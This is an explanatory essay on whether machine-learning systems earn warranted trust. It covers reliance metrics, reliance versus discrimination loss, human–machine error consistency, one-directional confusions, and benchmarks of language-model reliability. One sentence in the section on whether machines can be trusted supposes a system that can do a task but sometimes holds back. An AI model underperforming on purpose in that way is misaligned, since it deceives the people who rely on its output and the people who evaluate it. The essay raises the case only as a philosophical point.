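# Human-like properties of machine-learning systems and whether they earn trust

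## What warranted trust is and how it is measured

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from patterns in data rather than following a programmer's rules, and even their developers often cannot trace why a particular input produced a particular output. People still act on those outputs when they read medical scans, grant loans or ride in driverless cars. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy study both whether such systems deserve trust and what leads people to trust them, two questions that are easily confused. A recurring proposal is that trust would be better justified if machines resembled people in certain respects, since people trust doctors and drivers whose brains they cannot inspect.

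*Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a write-up by the research company Galois of a workshop talk from November 2021, uses drivers as an example. An examiner grants a licence after watching a candidate handle various situations on the road, without asking for the reasoning behind each decision, and other road users then more or less trust the new driver. They could ask for an explanation after a crash, but Galois doubts it would be worth much, because people confabulate, sincerely giving explanations that the evidence does not support. When Galois wrote, machines were already as accurate as humans at some tasks, including identifying skin lesions and transcribing telephone calls. If neither explanations nor a record of success accounts for why people trust humans more than machines, there must be another reason.

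Galois suggests that we trust people because they are teachable. A driving instructor can tell a careless novice that a pedestrian in the crosswalk means danger, and can expect the novice to behave differently next time, even when the light and the pedestrian's coat are different. The rule is easy to program, but on this view machines lack the dependable grasp of "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" needed to apply it. Galois therefore proposes teachability and robustness, and gives explanation a minor role.

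Researchers try to build at least four human-like properties into machines. Robustness means still giving the right answer when the input or setting changes in ways that should not matter. Introspection means that a system can access and report facts about itself, such as its internal states or how likely it is to be wrong. Adaptivity means changing behaviour after release in response to errors, feedback or new conditions, and Galois' teachability is one form of it. Transparency means showing how a system works or why it gave an output. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also includes information about a system's data and limitations in transparency. It distinguishes robustness from reliability, which it defines as dependable performance under specified conditions. For example, a driving test on dry roads measures a driver's reliability but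 gives little evidence of how well they would drive on ice.

The comparison with drivers raises the question of whether people ask too much of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics at least likely hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision makers are. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes later experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues found signs of that overestimate. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three scenarios, they rated their understanding of the human's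 process higher than their understanding of the algorithm's. Participants who first had to explain how the decision would be made gave lower ratings for both, but the ratings for the human expert fell further, and in some cases the gap closed. In another experiment, thinking about how they differed from a radiologist lowered people's ratings for the radiologist but not for the algorithm, which suggests that people project their own thinking onto other people. The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision process, not how much they trust it, but they cast doubt on the idea that people trust experts because they know how experts think.

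Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that an opaque machine may be as transparent as a person but rejects the conclusion that both should be held to the same standard. Hill's concern is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human minds developed slowly in similar environments and are opaque in much the same way, while AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. Hill writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an opaque system may produce new ways of being racist and new ways of hiding it. Hill adds that the double standard would lose its justification if there were one kind of AI, as slow to change as people are and as predictable after long observation. The dispute is therefore largely empirical, and Hill asserts the facts without measuring them. Still, the point explains why a half-hour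 driving test is decent evidence about a human candidate, since the examiner already knows a great deal about people in general.

The comparison also leaves out accountability. Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) notes that societies have ways of holding people accountable for their decisions. A driver who runs a red light may lose their licence or go to court. Some of what looks like trust in drivers is therefore trust in the police, insurers and drivers' own wish to stay out of trouble.

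### From vulnerability to warranted trust

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's decisions because they expect it to do what it is supposed to do. Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to do what people trust it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is the observable act of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. The three often do not match. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped users match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

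*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit account of how the first two concepts fit together. It begins with vulnerability: the question of trust arises only when a person sees some outcome as both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score meets both conditions, since a wrong score can lead to a default and the officer knows that the score may be wrong.

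The next element is anticipation. People trust others so that they can predict their behaviour well enough to work with them, and they trust machines for the same reason. The loan officer, for example, wants to rely on the score.

Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in terms of a contract, an explicit or implicit understanding of what the system is to do. The contract can be that the system will be accurate, protect private data, or treat two groups of applicants equally, and a person may trust the same system under one contract and distrust it under another. The contract also includes the context of use, because a model that classifies common medical samples well may fail on samples with rare features.

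When a contract is about accuracy, Jacovi and colleagues argue, trust depends largely on having access to the pattern that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but is usually right about some kinds of applicant and usually wrong about others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the user can anticipate when to believe the model, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

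A system is trustworthy under a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. People may not trust such a system, and they may trust one that is incapable. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust caused by a polished interface. A well-funded project may have both a good model and a polished interface, but a user who trusts the model because of the interface would still trust it if its predictions were made worse without the user knowing. They cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

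Trust can be unwarranted even when the system is excellent, in which case the user avoids harm only by luck. Distrust can also be warranted, and a user who distrusts a system because it cannot keep a contract can still benefit from what it does well. It is therefore a mistake for a developer to aim only at increasing trust.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two causes of warranted trust. They call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's observable reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. For this, the user must understand how the system really reached its output, and that process must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which amounts to a short chain of yes-or-no questions, is easy to read, but it gives a layperson no intrinsic trust in a specialist task without some idea of what good reasoning in that task looks like.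 Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use or a set of test cases with known answers. All of this evidence is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases must resemble the cases that will come up later, their labels must be right, and a pass must actually imply that the system can keep the contract.

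On this view, a driving licence and the accident record of a fleet of driverless cars are both extrinsic evidence. Hill's worry then concerns the evaluation scheme. Our long familiarity with people justifies inferring from a few tested situations how a human candidate will handle the many untested ones, but for a new kind of machine someone has to justify that inference separately.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

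Many philosophers would object to speaking of trust in AI at all. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different writers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. (Reliance here means expecting something to go on performing, whereas experimenters use the word for following advice.) Patients, for example, expect a physician to act in their interest as well as prescribe correctly. A patient whose doctor fails that expectation may feel betrayed and demand an apology, while a person whose car will not start is merely disappointed. An AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on this view people can rely on it, but talk of trusting it is a figure of speech or a confusion.

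Jacovi and colleagues answer that people attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not they should, and so feel betrayed by them in a way they never feel betrayed by a stool. This may well be right about human psychology, but it is a weak reply to the philosophers. Feeling betrayed by something without intentions could be a mistake, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that an AI has no real intent.

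A better reply is that accounts of trust between people require something like goodwill as well as competence because a competent doctor can still decide not to help a patient. Software that classifies scans makes no such decision. If it performs well across the conditions it will be used in, the remaining worry is about the people who built it and run it. Some of the positions that Durán and Pozzi collect shift the moral part of trust toward those people. One holds that trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. Another lets users give the system some discretionary authority but places the accompanying moral expectations on its designers. A third position instead drops the moral part and treats trust as relying on a system without monitoring it.

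The reply works for tools whose performance does not depend on anything like aims of their own. It would be weaker for a system that could do a task but sometimes held back. Most of the systems in the experiments that follow do things like label images or flag risky loans, and for these the objection bears more on blame than on measurement. People should be the ones to apologize and be held accountable. Either way, it is still sensible to ask whether a user's willingness to be vulnerable depends on what the system can do, and experimenters can test this.

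### Measuring trust and reliance

Jacovi and colleagues describe a three-step test based on the causal definition. The evaluator measures how much people trust the system, changes its trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The result should also include the direction of the change, since a rise in trust after the system was made worse would not be evidence of warranted trust. The test also takes time, because users can respond to a change in the system only if they have some way of noticing it.

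The obvious way to measure trust is with questionnaires that ask people how far they trust a system, how confident they feel in their decisions or how useful they found the advice. Trust is an attitude, and the answers describe that attitude, but they predict behaviour poorly. Someone may report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, or follow a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

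Behavioural measures avoid self-report. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the system's advice. However, a person can agree with a machine 90% of the time because both are good at the task, without having used the advice. To get round this, experimenters have participants answer, see the advice and then answer again, a design psychologists call a judge-advisor system. It yields the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the advice, and identifies the cases in which following the advice could make a difference.

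| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person correctly followed the system |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person correctly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right (the first row) and not following it when it is wrong (the third row). Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers often report relative AI reliance, which is the share of cases in the first two rows that fall in the first, and relative self-reliance, which is the share of cases in the last two rows that fall in the third.

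Committing to a first answer might change how people treat the advice. The little evidence on this is reassuring. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and showed them the machine's recommendation either with the question or after they had given a first answer. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experimenters use these measures. It covers 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, that tested people with AI advice and measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. In 20 of them, participants answered, saw the advice, and then answered again. Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the agreement fraction, and eight the switch fraction. None of these measures alone separates good reliance from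 bad. Thirteen papers measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. Twenty of the 22 also used subjective measures such as questionnaires.

Attempts to change people's reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. Helpful measures included second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Showing the system's uncertainty is listed among the measures with no explicit effect. The negative group includes difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which are conditions under which people relied badly, not remedies that backfired. The count also gives small and large effects the same weight. It therefore does not show whether most remedies work or fail.

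Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Jacovi and colleagues had warned that an experiment does not measure trust if the participant risks nothing. They reviewed a benchmark of datasets for research on explaining language models and found only two or three tasks that both required real effort and had something at stake. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong label on a film review loses a few cents at most. We can therefore learn more from such studies about how people handle advice than about how a doctor or a judge would come to trust a system. Nearly all the measures also assume that each question has one right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that this assumption fits badly with generative AI, because people can accept part of its output, edit it or argue with it.

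### Two ways of losing performance

Error counts can also suggest the wrong cause. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the literature. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little. Yet most of the errors experimenters count are cases in which people accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

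Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often people follow the system from which cases they choose. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Where the two agree there is nothing to choose. They then compare four scores:

- R, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks the recommendation more likely to be right.
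- R∅, the baseline, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and always following the person.
- B is the score that real participants achieve.
- Rm is the best score that an ideal decision maker could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants do.

The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most that a person and machine together could gain over the better of the two alone, and it is the unit for measuring two kinds of loss. Reliance loss, (R − Rm)/Δ, results from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rm − B)/Δ, results from following it in the wrong cases.

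Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 clear cases and 30% of the 50 unclear ones, where the person is right 70% of the time.

| How the person uses the advice | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows it in the clear cases only (R) | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Follows it in all clear cases and 30 murky ones (Rm) | 45 + 9 + 14 = 68 |
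| Always follows it (R∅) | 45 + 15 = 60 |
| Follows it in a random 80% of cases (B) | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Never follows it | 5 + 35 = 40 |

Here Δ is 80 − 60 = 20. The person who follows the advice in a random 80% of cases has a reliance loss of (80 − 68)/20 = 0.6 and a discrimination loss of (68 − 56)/20 = 0.6. The losses add up to 1.2, and a total above 1 means the person did worse than the better blanket policy.

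The example reproduces the contradiction. The person gets 56 answers right against the AI's 60, so they seem to need more trust in it. But they follow wrong advice in 32 cases and reject right advice in only 12, so they also seem to need less. The ideal rate of following is 50%, so the person does over-rely. If a general warning brought their rate down to exactly 50%, but they still chose at random which advice to follow, reliance loss would fall to zero, discrimination loss would rise to 1.5, and their score would drop to 50. Adjusting only the overall level of trust can therefore make performance worse. If the person instead kept following 80% of the advice but learned to tell clear cases from murky ones, they would score 68.

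Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideally combining their judgment with the AI's would barely have beaten following the AI every time, so the study left little room for gains from teamwork. Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem by matching the AI's accuracy to the participants' on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Participants working with the AI did beat both the AI alone and people alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had kept them from doing better still. The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. In the third experiment,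 the one on re-arrest, participants did better at stating a probability than at answering yes or no.

The finding about discrimination depends on how good the ideal decision maker is. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat the collected data as the whole truth about each case, which gives this ideal decision maker something close to hindsight and inflates the part of the loss that no real person could have avoided. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which removes much of that advantage.

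## How the errors of machines differ from those of people

Accuracy measures how often a system is wrong, but not which cases it gets wrong. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that both matter when deciding whether to hand over control. Suppose a radiologist misreads 10 scans in every 100 and a program misreads the same 10. Letting the program read all the scans would add no errors, so on Lipton's view it may count as trustworthy, in the sense that giving it control has no expected downside. Now suppose the program misreads only 8 scans, but the radiologist would have read all 8 correctly. The program is more accurate than the radiologist, yet the hospital has a reason to keep the radiologist checking its work.

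The same numbers can also justify preferring the second program. A radiologist who works with the first program still gets 10 scans wrong, since neither can correct the other. With the second program, at least one of the two is right about every scan, so a team that always knew which to believe would make no errors. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the admission-test experiment described above, similarly argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in an ideal team, the mistakes of the person and the AI would overlap as little as possible. In another of their tasks, which used Amazon book reviews, the AI's errors correlated much more strongly with people's, and AI assistance improved performance less. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people also tended to err where the AI did, and suggests that well-placed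 trust would improve decisions more if their errors differed.

Human-like errors make a machine a harmless replacement for a person, while different errors make it a more useful second opinion, provided people listen to it. They may stop listening to a machine that contradicts them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this mathematically in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* The user in their model ignores advice when confident and follows it with some probability when unsure. That probability falls with the share of confident judgments that the AI contradicts, so if the AI disagrees with 30% of them, the user follows its advice in only 70% of the unsure cases. Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AIs, one that imitates the person where the person is confident and one trained to be right where the person is unsure. In tests that simulated users from real data on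 human accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI.

Under this remedy, the imitating AI repeats the user's view, mistakes included, when the user is confident. This agreement leads the user to follow the other AI more often. Trust that comes from agreement instead of accuracy is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even if it leads to better decisions. The model also assumes that confident people never change their minds, so correcting them has no value in the model.

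Whether machines in fact err like people is an empirical question. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that societies have had a long time to learn to catch human errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after surgery. Such precautions work because human errors follow patterns, and Schneier and Sanders name four:

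- People err at the edge of their knowledge, so most would fail at calculus but few would fail at simple sums.
- Their errors cluster, so that one calculus mistake makes others likely.
- Their errors become more or less frequent with fatigue and distraction.
- People who make such errors often admit that they do not know.

Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, err differently from people. The models' errors seem random and fairly evenly spread over topics, and a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or absurdly wrong. It might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They acknowledge that some oddities are more human than they look. For example, small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls. The essay gives examples instead of measurements,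 and it describes the models of early 2025.

### Error consistency

Researchers have compared human and machine errors most thoroughly on images, because they can show the same pictures to both. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether two judges make the same errors, since each can get 90% of the pictures right and fail on entirely different ones. How often they agree is also a poor measure, because two accurate judges will agree on most pictures even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which is how much two judges err on the same inputs beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies.

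The calculation starts from two judges whose errors are unrelated. If they are right with probabilities p1 and p2, both are right on a share p1p2 of the pictures and both are wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Adding these gives the agreement to expect by chance:

expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this level as a fraction of the most there could be:

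κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a negative value means that they share fewer errors than expected by chance. The judges count as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong, even if one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a truck.

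If two judges are each right 90% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 85%, that is only slightly more than chance, and κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

| Out of 100 pictures | Unrelated errors | Judges who agree on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 82.5 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 2.5 |

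Each judge makes 10 errors, and they share 2.5 of them instead of the 1 expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. Suppose two equally accurate judges produce the observed agreement because one copies the other on some trials and answers independently on the rest. κ is the share of trials that are copied. In this example, the second judge behaves as if copying the first on 17% of the pictures.

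Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. They used data from ten people who had each seen altered pictures for a fifth of a second and assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these, κ averaged 0.331 between people, but was 0.068 between people and the network ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Between the two networks, κ was 0.711. In general, errors were more alike between networks than between people. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the pictures that mixed shape and texture.

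These networks are now old, and the early studies usually reported κ without error bars. Klein and colleagues went back to a larger dataset from 2021, in which 52 models and typically four to six people had classified pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded answers and recalculated the results to see how much κ would vary by chance. The main finding, that people err more like each other than like the models, still held, but most of the ranking of models did not because neighbouring models' margins of error overlapped. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how brain-like models are, any of the top ten could have been the second most human-like in its errors. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge, because even 400 leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 in κ, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines.

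They also describe a weakness of κ that more trials would not fix. It cannot be high when two judges differ much in accuracy. Suppose a person gets 75% of pictures right and a machine gets 95%, and the machine fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong. This machine meets Lipton's condition for handing over control. But the two are both right or both wrong on only 80% of the pictures, chance would give 72.5%, and κ is only 0.27. A low κ is therefore poor evidence that replacing a person with a machine would do harm. The useful figure is the share of the machine's errors that a person would have avoided. Pairs of people also tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a machine, so some of the gap in κ may reflect accuracy alone.

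Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, partly addressed the problem by comparing models and people at matched levels of difficulty. They used the same dataset and grouped the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy. Models trained on both pictures and text had the most consistently human-like errors, while the order of the other designs depended on the difficulty. No model's errors resembled people's as closely as people's errors resembled each other's. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two judges gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. Several models came close to the human level on this stricter measure for moderately distorted pictures, so models and people differ more in which pictures they get wrong than in the wrong labels they choose.

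### One-way mistakes

A model can also confuse categories in one direction only. It might label many breeds of dog "Labrador" but rarely label a Labrador as anything else. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for this pattern in about 83,000 human answers and in image models' answers to the same kinds of distorted pictures. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 categories, they compared how often people or models mistook the first category for the second with how often they did the reverse.

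People's answers were lopsided for 71% of the pairs and the models' for 54%. Among those lopsided pairs, the two error rates differed by about 14 percentage points on average for models and only 4 for people. People have many slight leanings, while models have fewer but much stronger ones that lead them to give different objects the same few labels. The first comparison is less reliable than the second because it counts any difference, however small, as an imbalance. Training some models on distorted pictures brought their overall lopsidedness down to the human level, but they still did not have the human pattern because their leanings were weaker and spread across fewer pairs.

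One likely cause is that a model defaults to whatever was common in its training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL often mistook rare emotions in videos for common ones but seldom did the reverse, although the test contained equal numbers of each. The model confused pairs of common, similar emotions about equally often in both directions, as one would expect if it simply found them hard to tell apart.

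For a user, a strong error in one direction is in some ways better than scattered weak ones. A user who knows that a program overuses the label "Labrador" can double-check that label and accept the others. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust in a system's accuracy depends on this kind of pattern. The pattern also conflicts with the idea that machine errors are random.

### What a person adds to a more accurate machine

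Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested whether partners who make different errors form better teams. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". All 13 programs, which had learned from imperfect human labels, were more accurate (85% to 90%) than the three sets of human labels (82% to 83%). Liu and colleagues then paired one program with a person or another program and calculated two results. The ideal result counts a picture as correct if either partner is right. The realistic result comes from a simple rule that keeps the program's answer unless its stated confidence is low, and then uses the partner's answer.

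| Team | Partner's own accuracy | Ideal result | Realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | – | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Program and a person | 81.9% | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Program and the best second program | up to 90.0% | 92.3% | 87.3% |

The less accurate human partner helped more than a better program did. The ideal results imply a κ of about 0.1 for the program and the person, and about 0.56 for the program and the 90% accurate second program. They also imply that the person was right on 72% of the pictures that the program got wrong, which is the figure needed for Lipton's argument. The simple rule captured a little under half of the possible gain, because it had to guess from the program's confidence when to prefer the person.

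Liu and colleagues also found that pictures people took longer to label, or disagreed about, were harder for programs too, but pictures on which the programs had little confidence were only slightly harder for people. So when a person finds a case hard, the machine is more likely to fail on it, but it may also fail on cases that feel easy. These results come from a single set of tiny pictures and from programs deliberately trained on faulty labels. Programs trained on clean labels do far better on CIFAR-10, which would leave a person much less to correct.

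### Easy questions that models miss

Language models can fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at tasks that people find hard, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that bigger and more heavily trained models solved more hard problems but did not become dependable on easy ones. The newer models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers instead. The models tested included early versions of GPT-4, so the result describes a generation that much stronger models have since replaced.

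*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current picture. The researchers, who work at Google, started with AI blunders that had spread on social media and sorted them into 23 elementary skills. They then wrote new questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing for a leading model to miss. At least one of five leading models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

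Four people tried each question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and Kelly and colleagues dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 questions remained. Each had three variants that changed details such as names or layout but kept the logic, making 136 families of four and 544 prompts in total, most with a picture. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

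The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues added a much stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets one of its six answers to one prompt wrong and everything else right, this score drops from 1 to 1/3 for that family, because only a third of the ways to pick four of the six answers avoid the wrong one.

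| Model | One answer right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Almost every model could solve almost every family at least once, so the failures rarely came from a complete lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29 points behind when 16 answers in a row had to be correct. Refusals, which counted as failures, account for about 4 of those points.

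The test does not show that people are more dependable than models. Individuals got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, less than the best models did on single answers, even though the selection had removed questions people found hard. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times or gave them the variants. The results are more informative about where errors occur.

People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Models had the opposite order, from 98% in mathematics down to 83% in vision. Across 19 narrower types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models.

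The figure of −0.64 needs some caution because the human scores cover all 315 candidate questions and the model scores cover only the final 136, so only the order of the tasks is comparable. The selection of questions may also have created some of the reversal. Where models are strong, as in mathematics, an author probably had to write a fiddlier question to make one fail, and people also make mistakes on fiddly questions, particularly without a calculator. A random sample of everyday tasks might show a weaker reversal. The final questions provide some evidence of a real difference, since models did no better on those that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three of the four solved (93%).

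These results bear on Schneier and Sanders's claims. If the edge of a person's knowledge is where questions become hard for people, the models' errors do not cluster there. The errors are also spread unevenly over topics, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting. Allowing more reasoning before the answer did little to reduce these perceptual errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the share of mathematical families with 16 correct answers from 55% to 98%, but the share of vision families only from 67% to 70%.

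The claim about clustering holds up better. Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three, whereas a model that lacked the necessary skill should tend to fail all four. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 would mean unrelated failures. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions had been independent. When a model failed any version in a family, it usually missed just one. Seeing a model solve a problem therefore tells a user less than they might expect about whether it will solve the next one like it. People's mistakes probably cluster more, but confirming this would require giving people the same test.

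Different models often fail on the same version, so the errors are not random even though they cluster weakly. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed a particular spatial puzzle, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions together produced 11. Something in that version causes the errors, even if a person reading all four cannot see what it is.

Many individual mistakes also look human. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the familiar solution to a riddle whose details had changed. People fell for similar traps. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

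Developers' models differ in how often they admit uncertainty when wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The models rarely declined to give a definite answer. An AI judge labelled the responses, and a second judge found lower rates but the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers, so a model that hedges more when wrong may hedge more all the time. Assessing calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, requires comparing hedging in correct and incorrect answers.

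### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time poses a different problem from one that is wrong now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 85 half the time and 95 the other half. Its average answer is 90, so bias² is 10² = 100. Each answer is 5 away from the average, so the variance is 5² = 25. The average squared error is (15² + 5²) / 2 = 125, which equals bias² plus variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error due to variance, here 25/125 or 20%, the error-incoherence. A value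 of 0 means that the model errs the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors follow no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, they use an equivalent formula for probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more erratic, although their average accuracy was about the same. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison does not prove that length causes the inconsistency, because a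 model may also reason for longer on the attempts in which it has found no clear solution.

Geirhos and colleagues note that people may make more errors towards the end of an experiment, though the effect is typically small. A model does not tire over a working day, but its errors become less predictable over a long chain of steps, which is the nearest parallel to fatigue in these studies.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. All the models in the study are well behind current ones, but the results in *Humanity's First Exam* are consistent with the finding on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, and four tries at each prompt raised its score only to 97.9%, so nearly all its failures were on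 prompts it failed every time. If its errors had been random and equally frequent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families instead of 92.4%. The much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gained more from four tries, which raised its score from 69% to 84%.

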